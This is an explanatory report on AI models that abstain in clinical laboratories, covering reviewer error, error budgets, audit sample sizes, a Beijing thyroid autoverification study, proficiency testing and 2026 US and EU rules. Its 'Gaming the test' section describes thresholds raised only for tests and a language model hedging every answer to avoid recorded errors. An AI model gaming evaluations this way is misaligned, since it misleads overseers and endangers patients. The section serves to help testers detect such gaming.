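A "wrong blood in tube" error occurs when the blood comes from someone other than the person named on the label. *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors* estimates the rate at one in 1,000 samples, which is probably too low, and reports that laboratory staff often miss these errors because they have so many samples to check. *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control*, a review, describes two studies by Strylewicz and Doctor that compared experts with a statistical model. In the first, they altered glucose and HbA1c results from a diabetes trial to imitate mix-ups.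 The model had an AUROC of 0.79 and the best expert 0.73, where 0.5 would be random guessing. In the second, the model did better than 7 of 11 experts and no worse than the other four.

Half of the later samples that experts reviewed in the first study contained errors, but in routine work the proportion is closer to one in 1,000. Suppose a laboratory used a model with an AUROC of 0.79 to decide which samples a person should check, and set it to catch 80% of mix-ups. If the scores for correct and mixed-up samples follow bell curves of equal width, the model would hold about 3,800 of every 10,000 samples for review, and only eight of those would be real mix-ups. A reviewer who finds one error in about 480 held samples may well stop looking closely.

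Reviewers also differ in their judgments, which varied widely among the two medical biochemists, two trainee doctors and three technicians in the Turkish study by Ünlü Gül and colleagues. Çinpolat describes manual review as subjective and heavily dependent on experience, and notes that many laboratories are short of specialists and technicians. Developers may therefore have to measure human accuracy separately for each reviewer or grade of staff instead of relying on a single figure.

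Judging from other fields, the results a model holds for review are probably harder for people too. In Jabbour's study, clinicians working without AI made the right treatment decision for 62% of the conditions whose predictions the researchers withheld from other clinicians, compared with 77% for the rest. A technologist's average accuracy over all results therefore probably overstates their accuracy on the held ones.

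Abstention also changes the mix of results that reviewers see. In the Thai blood counts, about 31% of all results needed review, but about 70% of those that XGBoost held at its looser setting did. Someone reviewing that queue may come to expect faults and hold good results too. In the queue for mislabelled tubes, reviewers could come to expect no fault and release bad results. Reviewers can also miss problems they are shown, as readers in the MAVARIC trial did when they overlooked abnormal cells that the machine had presented to them.

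Staff could also lose skill. They learn what a normal result looks like by seeing thousands of them, and software that releases the easy ones removes that practice. A laboratory could have new staff review a share of routine results, though this would take time. Total workload should fall when software releases more results, but each remaining case takes more thought, so a manager who cuts staff in proportion to the drop in cases may leave too few people to review the rest properly.

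### One error limit for the model and the reviewer

A patient does not care whether the software or the technologist made the mistake. If c is coverage, r the model's selective risk and h now the reviewer's error rate on deferred cases,

total error = c × r + (1 − c) × h

The clinicians in Jabbour's study made every decision themselves, so for them r is the clinicians' error rate when a prediction was visible. On the 107 conditions whose predictions stayed visible, their treatment accuracy was 77% without AI and 83% in the group that had the other 28 predictions withheld. Across all 135 conditions, their error rate works out at about 26.1% without AI, 25.4% with every prediction shown and 22.8%, the lowest of the three, with the 28 withheld. A simulation that assumed clinicians would do as well on the withheld conditions as they did without AI would have given 21.4%, so nearly a third of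 the expected improvement over no AI did not appear. That estimate is rough, because the fall in accuracy on the withheld conditions, from 62% without AI to 55%, was not statistically significant. It also counts a missed treatment and an unneeded one as equally bad, whereas Jabbour and colleagues think that missed treatments may do more harm in respiratory failure.

Now suppose a laboratory has 1,000 results and is choosing between two thresholds:

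| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Results the model releases | 800 | 600 |
| Wrong releases by the model | 16 (2%) | 6 (1%) |
| Results the reviewer decides | 200 | 400 |
| Reviewer's errors | 20 (10%) | 34 (8.5%) |
| Total errors | 36 (3.6%) | 40 (4.0%) |

The stricter threshold halves the model's selective risk but increases total errors by four. It moves 200 results from the model to the reviewer, who makes 14 errors on them, whereas the model would have made 10. These results are easier than the ones already in the queue, so the reviewer's average error rate also falls. This could mislead a manager who looks at the two error rates separately.

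If fatigue from the longer queue raises the reviewer's error rate on the original 200 results from 10% to 12%, the total rises to 44 errors. Before tightening a threshold, a laboratory should compare the errors the model would have made on the extra results with the errors the reviewer would make on them, plus any additional errors the reviewer would make on the rest of the queue.

A written error limit has to cover both terms. For a limit L, the highest selective risk that the model may have is

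r = (L − (1 − c) × h) / c

If the laboratory tolerates a total error rate of 3%, the reviewer's 20 errors at the looser threshold account for two of those three percentage points. The model can then be wrong on at most 1.25% of the results it releases, but its actual error rate is 2%. At the stricter threshold, the reviewer's errors alone exceed the 3% limit, so the laboratory would miss it even if the model made no errors.

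Improving the second test may then do more than moving the threshold. If the laboratory repeated the measurement on a fresh sample, with an error rate of 4% on all held results, the looser threshold would give 24 errors and the stricter one 22. Both would meet the limit, and the stricter one would now be slightly better.

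## Checking a system that abstains, and the 2026 review of US laboratory rules

A laboratory can keep a model and its reviewers within one error limit only if it counts the mistakes both make. The model's mistakes are harder to count because a technologist looks at every result the model holds for review but usually at none of those it releases.

### What to count

An auditor should review a random sample of released results to estimate the rate of wrong releases, and a random sample of held results to estimate the rate of needless abstentions, where the software could safely have released the result. The software can log coverage, the share of results it releases, without a review.

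Suppose software releases 7,500 of 10,000 results and holds 2,500. An auditor reviews 300 of the released results and finds 3 wrong, then reviews 100 of the held results and finds 60 correct. At those rates, the software wrongly released an estimated 75 results (1% of those released) and needlessly held an estimated 1,500 (60% of those held).

The 60% may be less wasteful than it looks, because a calibrated model with a 95% threshold will withhold answers in which it has 90% confidence, and nine in ten of those would have been right. The answers just below the threshold are the most informative. If 99% of them were right, the model is underconfident and the laboratory can lower the threshold. If only 85% were right, too many of the answers just above the threshold are probably wrong as well.

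Reviewers should not know which results the software released, since that could sway them. Even without that knowledge, they will miss some errors if they only re-examine the same number. A biotin supplement, for example, can distort thyroid results without making them look impossible. The laboratory should therefore repeat the test by another method for part of the sample.

### 151 clean checks in Beijing

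A thyroid study at Peking Union Medical College Hospital shows how little a small audit can establish. In *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles*, Gao, Ma and colleagues (2026) used about 1.2 million past results to design rules for five measurements: thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH), and the total and free forms of the thyroid hormones T3 and T4. The rules are the same kinds as those described earlier for the Turkish hospital. They include a set range for each hormone, a delta check covering the previous 60 days, and ten combinations of results that suggest interference or an unusual disorder.

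They tested the software in four stages:

| Stage | Cases or specimens | Released | Reported check of released results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated cases | 503 | 39.0% | All decisions compared with the expected ones |
| Five-day trial | 5,913 | 76.8% | 151 reviewed, none wrong |
| Three months of routine use | 57,488 | 75.2% | None |
| Routine use with revised ranges | 17,812 | 77.8% | None |

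Of the 503 simulated cases, 196 had normal thyroid function and 307 had a disorder or interference. The software released the normal cases and held the rest, as intended. This is good evidence that the programmers coded the rules correctly, but it can't give an error rate for real patients, because the researchers built the cases to test the rules. Only three of the cases imitated interference from antibodies.

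In the trial, the software released 4,540 results. Two senior technologists checked a random one in 30, or 151 results, and found no errors. The rule of three is a shortcut for the first section's calculation about error-free samples. If n checks find no errors, we can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3/n, which is about 2% for 151 checks. At that rate, the 43,224 results released during three months of routine use would have included about 860 errors. There is no evidence in the study of that many errors, but the audit was too small to rule them out.

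The study's methods section describes a review of every result in the trial, but its results section reports only the sample. If the technologists had reviewed all 4,540 released results and found no errors, they could have ruled out an error rate above about 0.07%.

An auditor who finds an error needs a larger sample to support the same claim:

| Errors found | Checks needed to exclude 2% | To exclude 1% | To exclude 0.1% |
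|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 240 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 310 | 630 | 6,300 |

The auditor must fix the sample size in advance, because someone who keeps adding checks until the numbers look good will pass a bad system too often. Missed errors also weaken the audit's result. If reviewers notice only 80% of wrong releases, 151 clean checks rule out only wrong-release rates above about 2.5%.

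These numbers are manageable for a busy laboratory. If the Beijing hospital had kept reviewing one in 30 released results during its three months of routine use, it would have checked about 1,440. If it had found no errors among them, it could have ruled out an error rate above about 0.2%.

The evidence on needless abstentions is inconsistent. In the trial, reviewers found none in a sample of one in ten held results, or about 137. In routine use, the researchers examined 381 held results and found that the software had held 36 (9.4%) only because a hormone level fell outside the set range. They later judged the ranges for total T3, free T3 and total T4 too strict. At a rate of 9.4%, the trial sample should have contained about 13 such results, and the chance of finding none is below one in 100,000, so the reviewers probably applied a different standard in the trial.

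### Patient groups and the passage of time

The Beijing system used the same ranges for all ages, although free T3 is naturally higher in newborns and children. Adults supplied 96.7% of the specimens. If the trial sample had the same mix, about five of its 151 results came from children. Five checks without an error can rule out only error rates above about 45%. The study doesn't report error rates by age, sex, pregnancy or medication.

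In a one-week test of the ten combination rules, 14 of the 75 specimens that the software flagged came from infants and children. Endocrinologists thought those flags appropriate, so the high share doesn't prove that the rules treated children badly, but it suggests that an average over all patients may describe children poorly.

An auditor can solve the sampling problem by drawing a fixed number of results from each group. If 300 results from hospital wards and 300 from outpatient clinics are all correct, the auditor can exclude an error rate of 1% or more in each group. A single random sample of 600 might include only 60 ward results, which could exclude only a ward error rate of 5% or more, even if all were correct. To estimate the overall error rate, the auditor weights each group's rate by that group's share of all released results.

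The audit also has to continue after the launch. Suppose a laboratory reviews 300 released results a month, and 0.5% of the results it releases are normally wrong. It should find one or two errors a month. If it investigates whenever it finds five or more in a month, chance alone will cause an investigation about once every four and a half years. If the true error rate rises to 2%, the laboratory has a 71% chance of noticing in the first month and a 92% chance of noticing within two.

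Coverage can give a faster warning. The Beijing software handled about 620 specimens a day in routine use. If its true coverage was 75%, daily coverage would almost always fall between 70% and 80% if only chance were at work. A day at 60% would suggest a faulty analyser or a bad batch of reagent. Steady coverage is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because a small shift in every result can create errors without moving many results outside their ranges.

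### A proficiency test with samples to refuse

Ordinary proficiency testing measures how well a laboratory analyses samples that are fit for analysis. A testing programme for a model that abstains also needs samples the model should refuse, and a way to decide which samples those are.

For haemolysis, the organisers can use total allowable error (TEa) to decide when the model should abstain. They divide a clean blood sample, burst some of the cells in one half and measure potassium in both. The difference is the error caused by the damage. The model should withhold the result if this error exceeds TEa, but abstaining is needless if the error is well within TEa. Cases close to the limit are best left ungraded, since small measurement errors could change the right answer. The test could also include other cases the model should refuse, such as a tube contaminated with EDTA, a mislabelled sample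 or a microbe of a species absent from the model's training data.

Many of the cases can be digital files of analyser readings, images or spectra. A programme can send a thousand files as easily as five, though establishing the right answer for each still takes work. The programme would also need some physical samples, because a fault in the local analyser or scanner would not appear in a file prepared elsewhere.

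A round of the test could work like this:

1. The laboratory declares the model's version, its threshold and its usual coverage.
2. The programme sends new cases and, where it can, feeds them into the normal workflow without marking them as tests.
3. The model handles them at the threshold it uses for patients.
4. The programme grades three things separately: how many usable cases the model answered, how many of those answers were wrong, and how many unusable cases it released.

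Suppose a round has 800 usable cases and 200 unusable ones. To pass, a model must answer at least 70% of the usable cases, get no more than 2% of those answers wrong, and answer no more than 10% of the unusable cases.

| | Model that always answers | Model that always refuses | Model with a sensible threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable cases answered | 800 (100%) | 0 | 640 (80%) |
| Wrong among those answers | 40 (5%) | 0 | 6 (0.9%) |
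| Unusable cases released | 200 (100%) | 0 | 10 (5%) |
| Outcome | Fails | Fails | Passes |

These pass marks are only examples. A programme would have to justify its own, because TEa can't supply them.

A single combined score would be misleading. The third model released 650 results, of which 16 were wrong, a selective risk of 2.5%. But a fifth of the test cases were unusable, far more than in most laboratories. If only 1% of a laboratory's samples were unusable, and the model performed as well on each kind of sample as it did in the test, its selective risk would be about 1.0%.

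### Gaming the test

A laboratory can improve its score on a proficiency test by giving less specific answers than it gives doctors. In microbiology, for instance, naming only a microbe's genus is easier than naming its species. CMS addressed this in its 2022 rule by requiring laboratories to identify microbes in proficiency tests to the highest level that they report for patients.

The regulations already required laboratories to treat proficiency-testing (PT) samples like patients' samples. But while reapproving PT programmes, CMS found laboratories "inappropriately deciding whether to participate in a PT event" based on the level of reporting the programme required. Its advisory committee had suggested that laboratories declare their usual practice to the programme and that inspectors act on any discrepancy. CMS proposed the stricter wording, "highest", so that the test would match what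 laboratories report to doctors.

The same rule would suit an abstaining model, which should take the test at its usual threshold and give answers as specific as those it gives for patients. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of ordinary cases and gets 3% of those answers wrong. For the test, the developer raises the threshold, and the model answers 50% of ordinary cases and gets 0.5% of those answers wrong. A programme that grades only the error rate would pass it. A programme that included 200 ordinary cases and compared the share answered with the laboratory's logs would detect the change, because a fall from 80% to 50% is far too large to be due to chance.

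A developer can also avoid recorded errors in less obvious ways, such as labelling difficult cases "invalid" and leaving them out of the count, or withdrawing the model from the tests it does worst on. A language model can add "interpret with caution" to every answer and so never be clearly wrong. The programme should therefore account for every case it sent, and grade a vague comment by what a doctor could do with it.

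Managers with turnaround-time targets and vendors paid for each released result also have an incentive to loosen the threshold after the test. Auditors should compare the threshold in the daily logs with the one declared for the test.

### When to validate a threshold again

A new version of a model can be more accurate overall and still release more wrong results at the old threshold. Suppose the old version, with a threshold of 95%, releases 7,000 of 10,000 stored results, 70 of them wrong. The new version assigns higher confidence to its results, so at the same threshold it releases 8,500, of which 170 are wrong. Selective risk has doubled from 1% to 2%. At a higher threshold, the new version might release 7,000 results with only 40 errors, but the laboratory would have to test other thresholds to find it.

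Several other changes can make a threshold unreliable:

| Change | Why the old threshold may fail | A sensible check |
|---|---|---|
| New analyser or reagent | The model receives slightly different readings | Run old and new side by side on fresh samples |
| New group of patients | The same score may carry a different risk | Audit that group separately |
| New error limit | Some acceptable results become wrong releases | Regrade earlier audits against the new limit |
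| New reviewers or longer queues | People may make more mistakes on held cases | Measure the reviewers' error rate again |

A potassium error of 0.4 mmol/L was within the CLIA acceptance limit before 2025 but is now outside it. A model's rate of wrong releases, measured against that limit, could therefore rise even if the model stayed the same.

When only the rules change, the most efficient check is to review the results that the old and new rules handle differently. After Gao and colleagues revised their ranges, coverage rose by 2.6 percentage points, or about 460 of the 17,812 specimens. The laboratory could have run both sets of rules on the same specimens to identify the extra releases, then reviewed them. A random sample of 460 released results would have contained only about 15 of the extra releases.

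Under US law, a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness normally needs a new FDA review. Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to make such a change without one if it follows a predetermined change control plan that the FDA has already authorised. Under FDA guidance for AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, a plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

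A plan for an abstention threshold might allow the manufacturer to move it between 90% and 97%. The protocol could require 3,000 released cases from several hospitals with no more than two errors, which would exclude error rates above about 0.2%. It should also set minimum coverage and a separate error limit for each important patient group.

Such a plan doesn't relieve a laboratory of its own duties. Under CLIA, a laboratory that introduces an unmodified FDA-cleared test must verify the manufacturer's main performance figures. If it modifies the test, it must establish its own figures before reporting patients' results. Moving a vendor's threshold beyond what the instructions allow arguably modifies the test, but the regulations do not mention abstention thresholds, so the cautious course is to treat the change as a modification.

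### The July 2026 request for information

The main CLIA regulations date from 1992 and fit software companies poorly. CDC's *April 2023 Interim Report to CLIAC* (2023), written for the committee that advises the government on laboratory rules, quotes CLIA's definition of a laboratory as a facility for examining "materials derived from the human body" to provide information for diagnosis, treatment or the assessment of health. A company that receives a digital image of a slide never handles the tissue. The report raised the possibility of defining data and images as specimens.

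The regulations recognise that several laboratories may contribute to one result. But the definition of "distributive testing" in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) covers laboratories that share the same specimen or a portion of it, and does not mention sharing data.

On 16 July 2026, CMS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asked the public how to update the regulations. CMS has received questions about whether "data-only facilities" need CLIA certificates, according to a passage reproduced in Discoveries in Health Policy's blog post *CMS RFI* (2026). These facilities interpret genetic data or digital images, or calculate risks, and some make medical-device software.

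The request also covers the use of AI to interpret results. Innolitics' *CMS Is Reopening the Boundary Between AI Medical-Device Software and Clinical Laboratories* (2026) reports that the agencies ask about the role of software in interpreting tissue slides and how laboratories verify it, including image quality, computers and monitors. The agencies also ask whether CLIA should address cloud analytics. Comments closed on 14 September. The request creates no duties, and no proposed CLIA rule appears to have followed by early December.

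Whether a data-only company needs a certificate matters for abstention because the company may control the threshold. If it runs one model on its own servers for 50 laboratories, it can change the threshold for all of them at once. A certified company would need a laboratory director and would be open to inspection under CLIA, but if the company has no certificate, each laboratory has to detect the change itself.

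The College of American Pathologists (CAP) opposed new rules written for particular technologies. But according to its *CLIA's future is on the table* (2026), CAP said in its comments that pathologists, not AI-enabled devices, interpret diagnostic tests, and that AI cannot be responsible for decisions about patients. It also asked regulators to preserve laboratories' flexibility in processing suboptimal specimens, which in practice includes deciding whether to withhold or release a doubtful result.

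CAP's best argument is that laboratories cannot adequately validate or monitor an AI system if the vendor withholds essential information as proprietary. A laboratory can count wrong releases without knowing how the model works, so not every trade secret is an obstacle. But it needs the version, threshold and confidence score behind each decision to tell whether a rise in errors came from a change in its patients or from an update to the system.

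The Association for Diagnostics & Laboratory Medicine, a professional society, had not yet taken a position when it told members that it was preparing a response. It noted that the request proposed no specific changes but could inform later ones.

### A payment proposal and a bill

Two weeks before the request, CMS had addressed part of the same question in a Medicare payment proposal. It argued that once a laboratory has finished its work, later algorithmic analysis of the stored data may not count as a laboratory test (Discoveries in Health Policy, 2026). On that reasoning, a company without a CLIA certificate could do the analysis. CMS proposed moving ten billing codes, including some for computational pathology (the analysis of digital slides by algorithms), from the laboratory fee schedule to the hospital outpatient payment system.

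A parallel proposal for physicians' services would let Medicare's regional contractors set the prices for the same ten codes, according to Discoveries in Health Policy's *Tying Together* (2026). The law firm Reed Smith's summary, *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for software as a medical service*, describes the hospital assignment as temporary.

In its comments, the Association for Molecular Pathology expressed "serious concerns" about removing the codes from the laboratory schedule. AABB (2026), which represents specialists in transfusion and related therapies, warned that the change could shift costs to patients and providers.

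CMS's distinction is plausible when software calculates a risk from a finished cholesterol result. It is weaker when software reads a digital slide, because the slide has no diagnostic result until a person or software interprets it. A model that abstains on a poor scan is also checking the quality of the laboratory's work, which makes it hard to treat the analysis as separate from that work.

A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Enhancing Clinical Laboratory Innovation and Access Act of 2026* (H.R. 8890, 2026), would put such analysis under CLIA by defining a laboratory to include a facility that analyses "patient-specific digital laboratory data". That term covers images of slides, genetic sequences and later analyses of such data, if they come with information that can identify the patient.

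The bill would also regulate laboratory operations under CLIA instead of the law that governs medical devices. Two years after enactment, a test that a laboratory developed itself would need "reasonable assurance" of analytical and clinical validity, meaning that it measures what it should and is reliable for its stated medical purpose. Neal Dunn of Florida introduced the bill on 19 May 2026, and the House referred it to two committees, but it is not law. The definitions quoted here set no limit on wrong releases.

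CMS has since finalised both annual payment rules. Muoio (2026), in *CMS’ final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B*, reported on the hospital rule in early November, and CMS announced the physician fee schedule on 4 November. The main contested changes for hospitals concerned drug discounts and payment differences between sites of care, so a company that bills under one of the ten codes should consult the rules themselves. A payment rule does not amend the CLIA regulations, and a laboratory that uses the software remains responsible for the results it reports.

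### The European position

Under the EU's 2017 regulation on in vitro diagnostic devices, whether software counts as a device depends first on its purpose. Software that examines data from specimens to provide diagnostic information can be a device in its own right, even if its maker never receives a specimen. A hospital laboratory can build software for its own use under lighter rules if it meets certain conditions.

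The EU's AI Act adds requirements for human oversight, record-keeping and accuracy, among others, for AI in devices that need outside certification, and these apply no earlier than August 2027. The Act also allows changes to be agreed in advance, so a change the developer specified at the first assessment does not count as a substantial modification when made later. Neither law sets a general maximum for wrong releases or needless abstentions.

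### Who answers for a mistake

In the United States, CLIA makes the laboratory director responsible to the regulator for the laboratory's operation, including the proper performance of any duties the director delegates. If the laboratory discovers that it has reported a wrong result, it must promptly notify whoever ordered the test and issue a corrected report. These requirements are already law, and they make no exception for results released by software.

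CLIA also covers delay, which is the usual harm from abstention. When a laboratory can't report a result within its normal time, it must decide whether to tell the doctor, based on how urgent the test is. Suppose software holds a potassium result of 6.9 mmol/L at two in the morning because the sample might be haemolysed, and nobody opens the queue until six. The software may have been right to hold the result, but the laboratory could still have broken the rule by not considering whether to warn the doctor of the delay. If the analysis had already established that the level was dangerous, a separate rule on critical values would have required an immediate alert.

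The laboratory owes those duties to the regulator. State law mainly determines whether an injured patient receives compensation, and a court would ask whether the laboratory met the standard of care. Evidence that it audited its releases, set the threshold for a stated reason and staffed the queue would help its defence more than a certificate and a passing proficiency score would.

A developer could be liable if a defect caused the harm, for example if an update lowered the threshold without warning. US courts have not settled when software alone counts as a product under product liability law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks state claims that would impose requirements beyond the FDA's own on a device that went through the agency's full premarket approval, as AutoPap did. That protection does not generally extend to devices cleared because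 they resemble an older one.

EU countries must apply a new product liability directive to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software and makes a manufacturer liable for a defect without proof of negligence. The patient must still show that the defect caused the harm, although a court can sometimes presume that it did.

The treating clinician is responsible for using the available information reasonably. A doctor who receives a plausible potassium result with no warning will often have good reason to rely on it. The doctor's conduct is harder to defend if the patient's heart tracing showed signs of a dangerous level, or if the laboratory withheld the result and asked for a new sample and the doctor did nothing. No US court appears to have decided how to divide responsibility when a diagnostic model abstains, so any general formula is opinion.

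A laboratory's contract can require the vendor to announce every change of version or threshold, log every released result and every abstention, and let the laboratory restore the previous version. The contract can also specify who must act on a held result at each hour of the day. The laboratory director keeps the duties CLIA assigns whatever the contract says, and can use it to obtain the records needed to carry them out.
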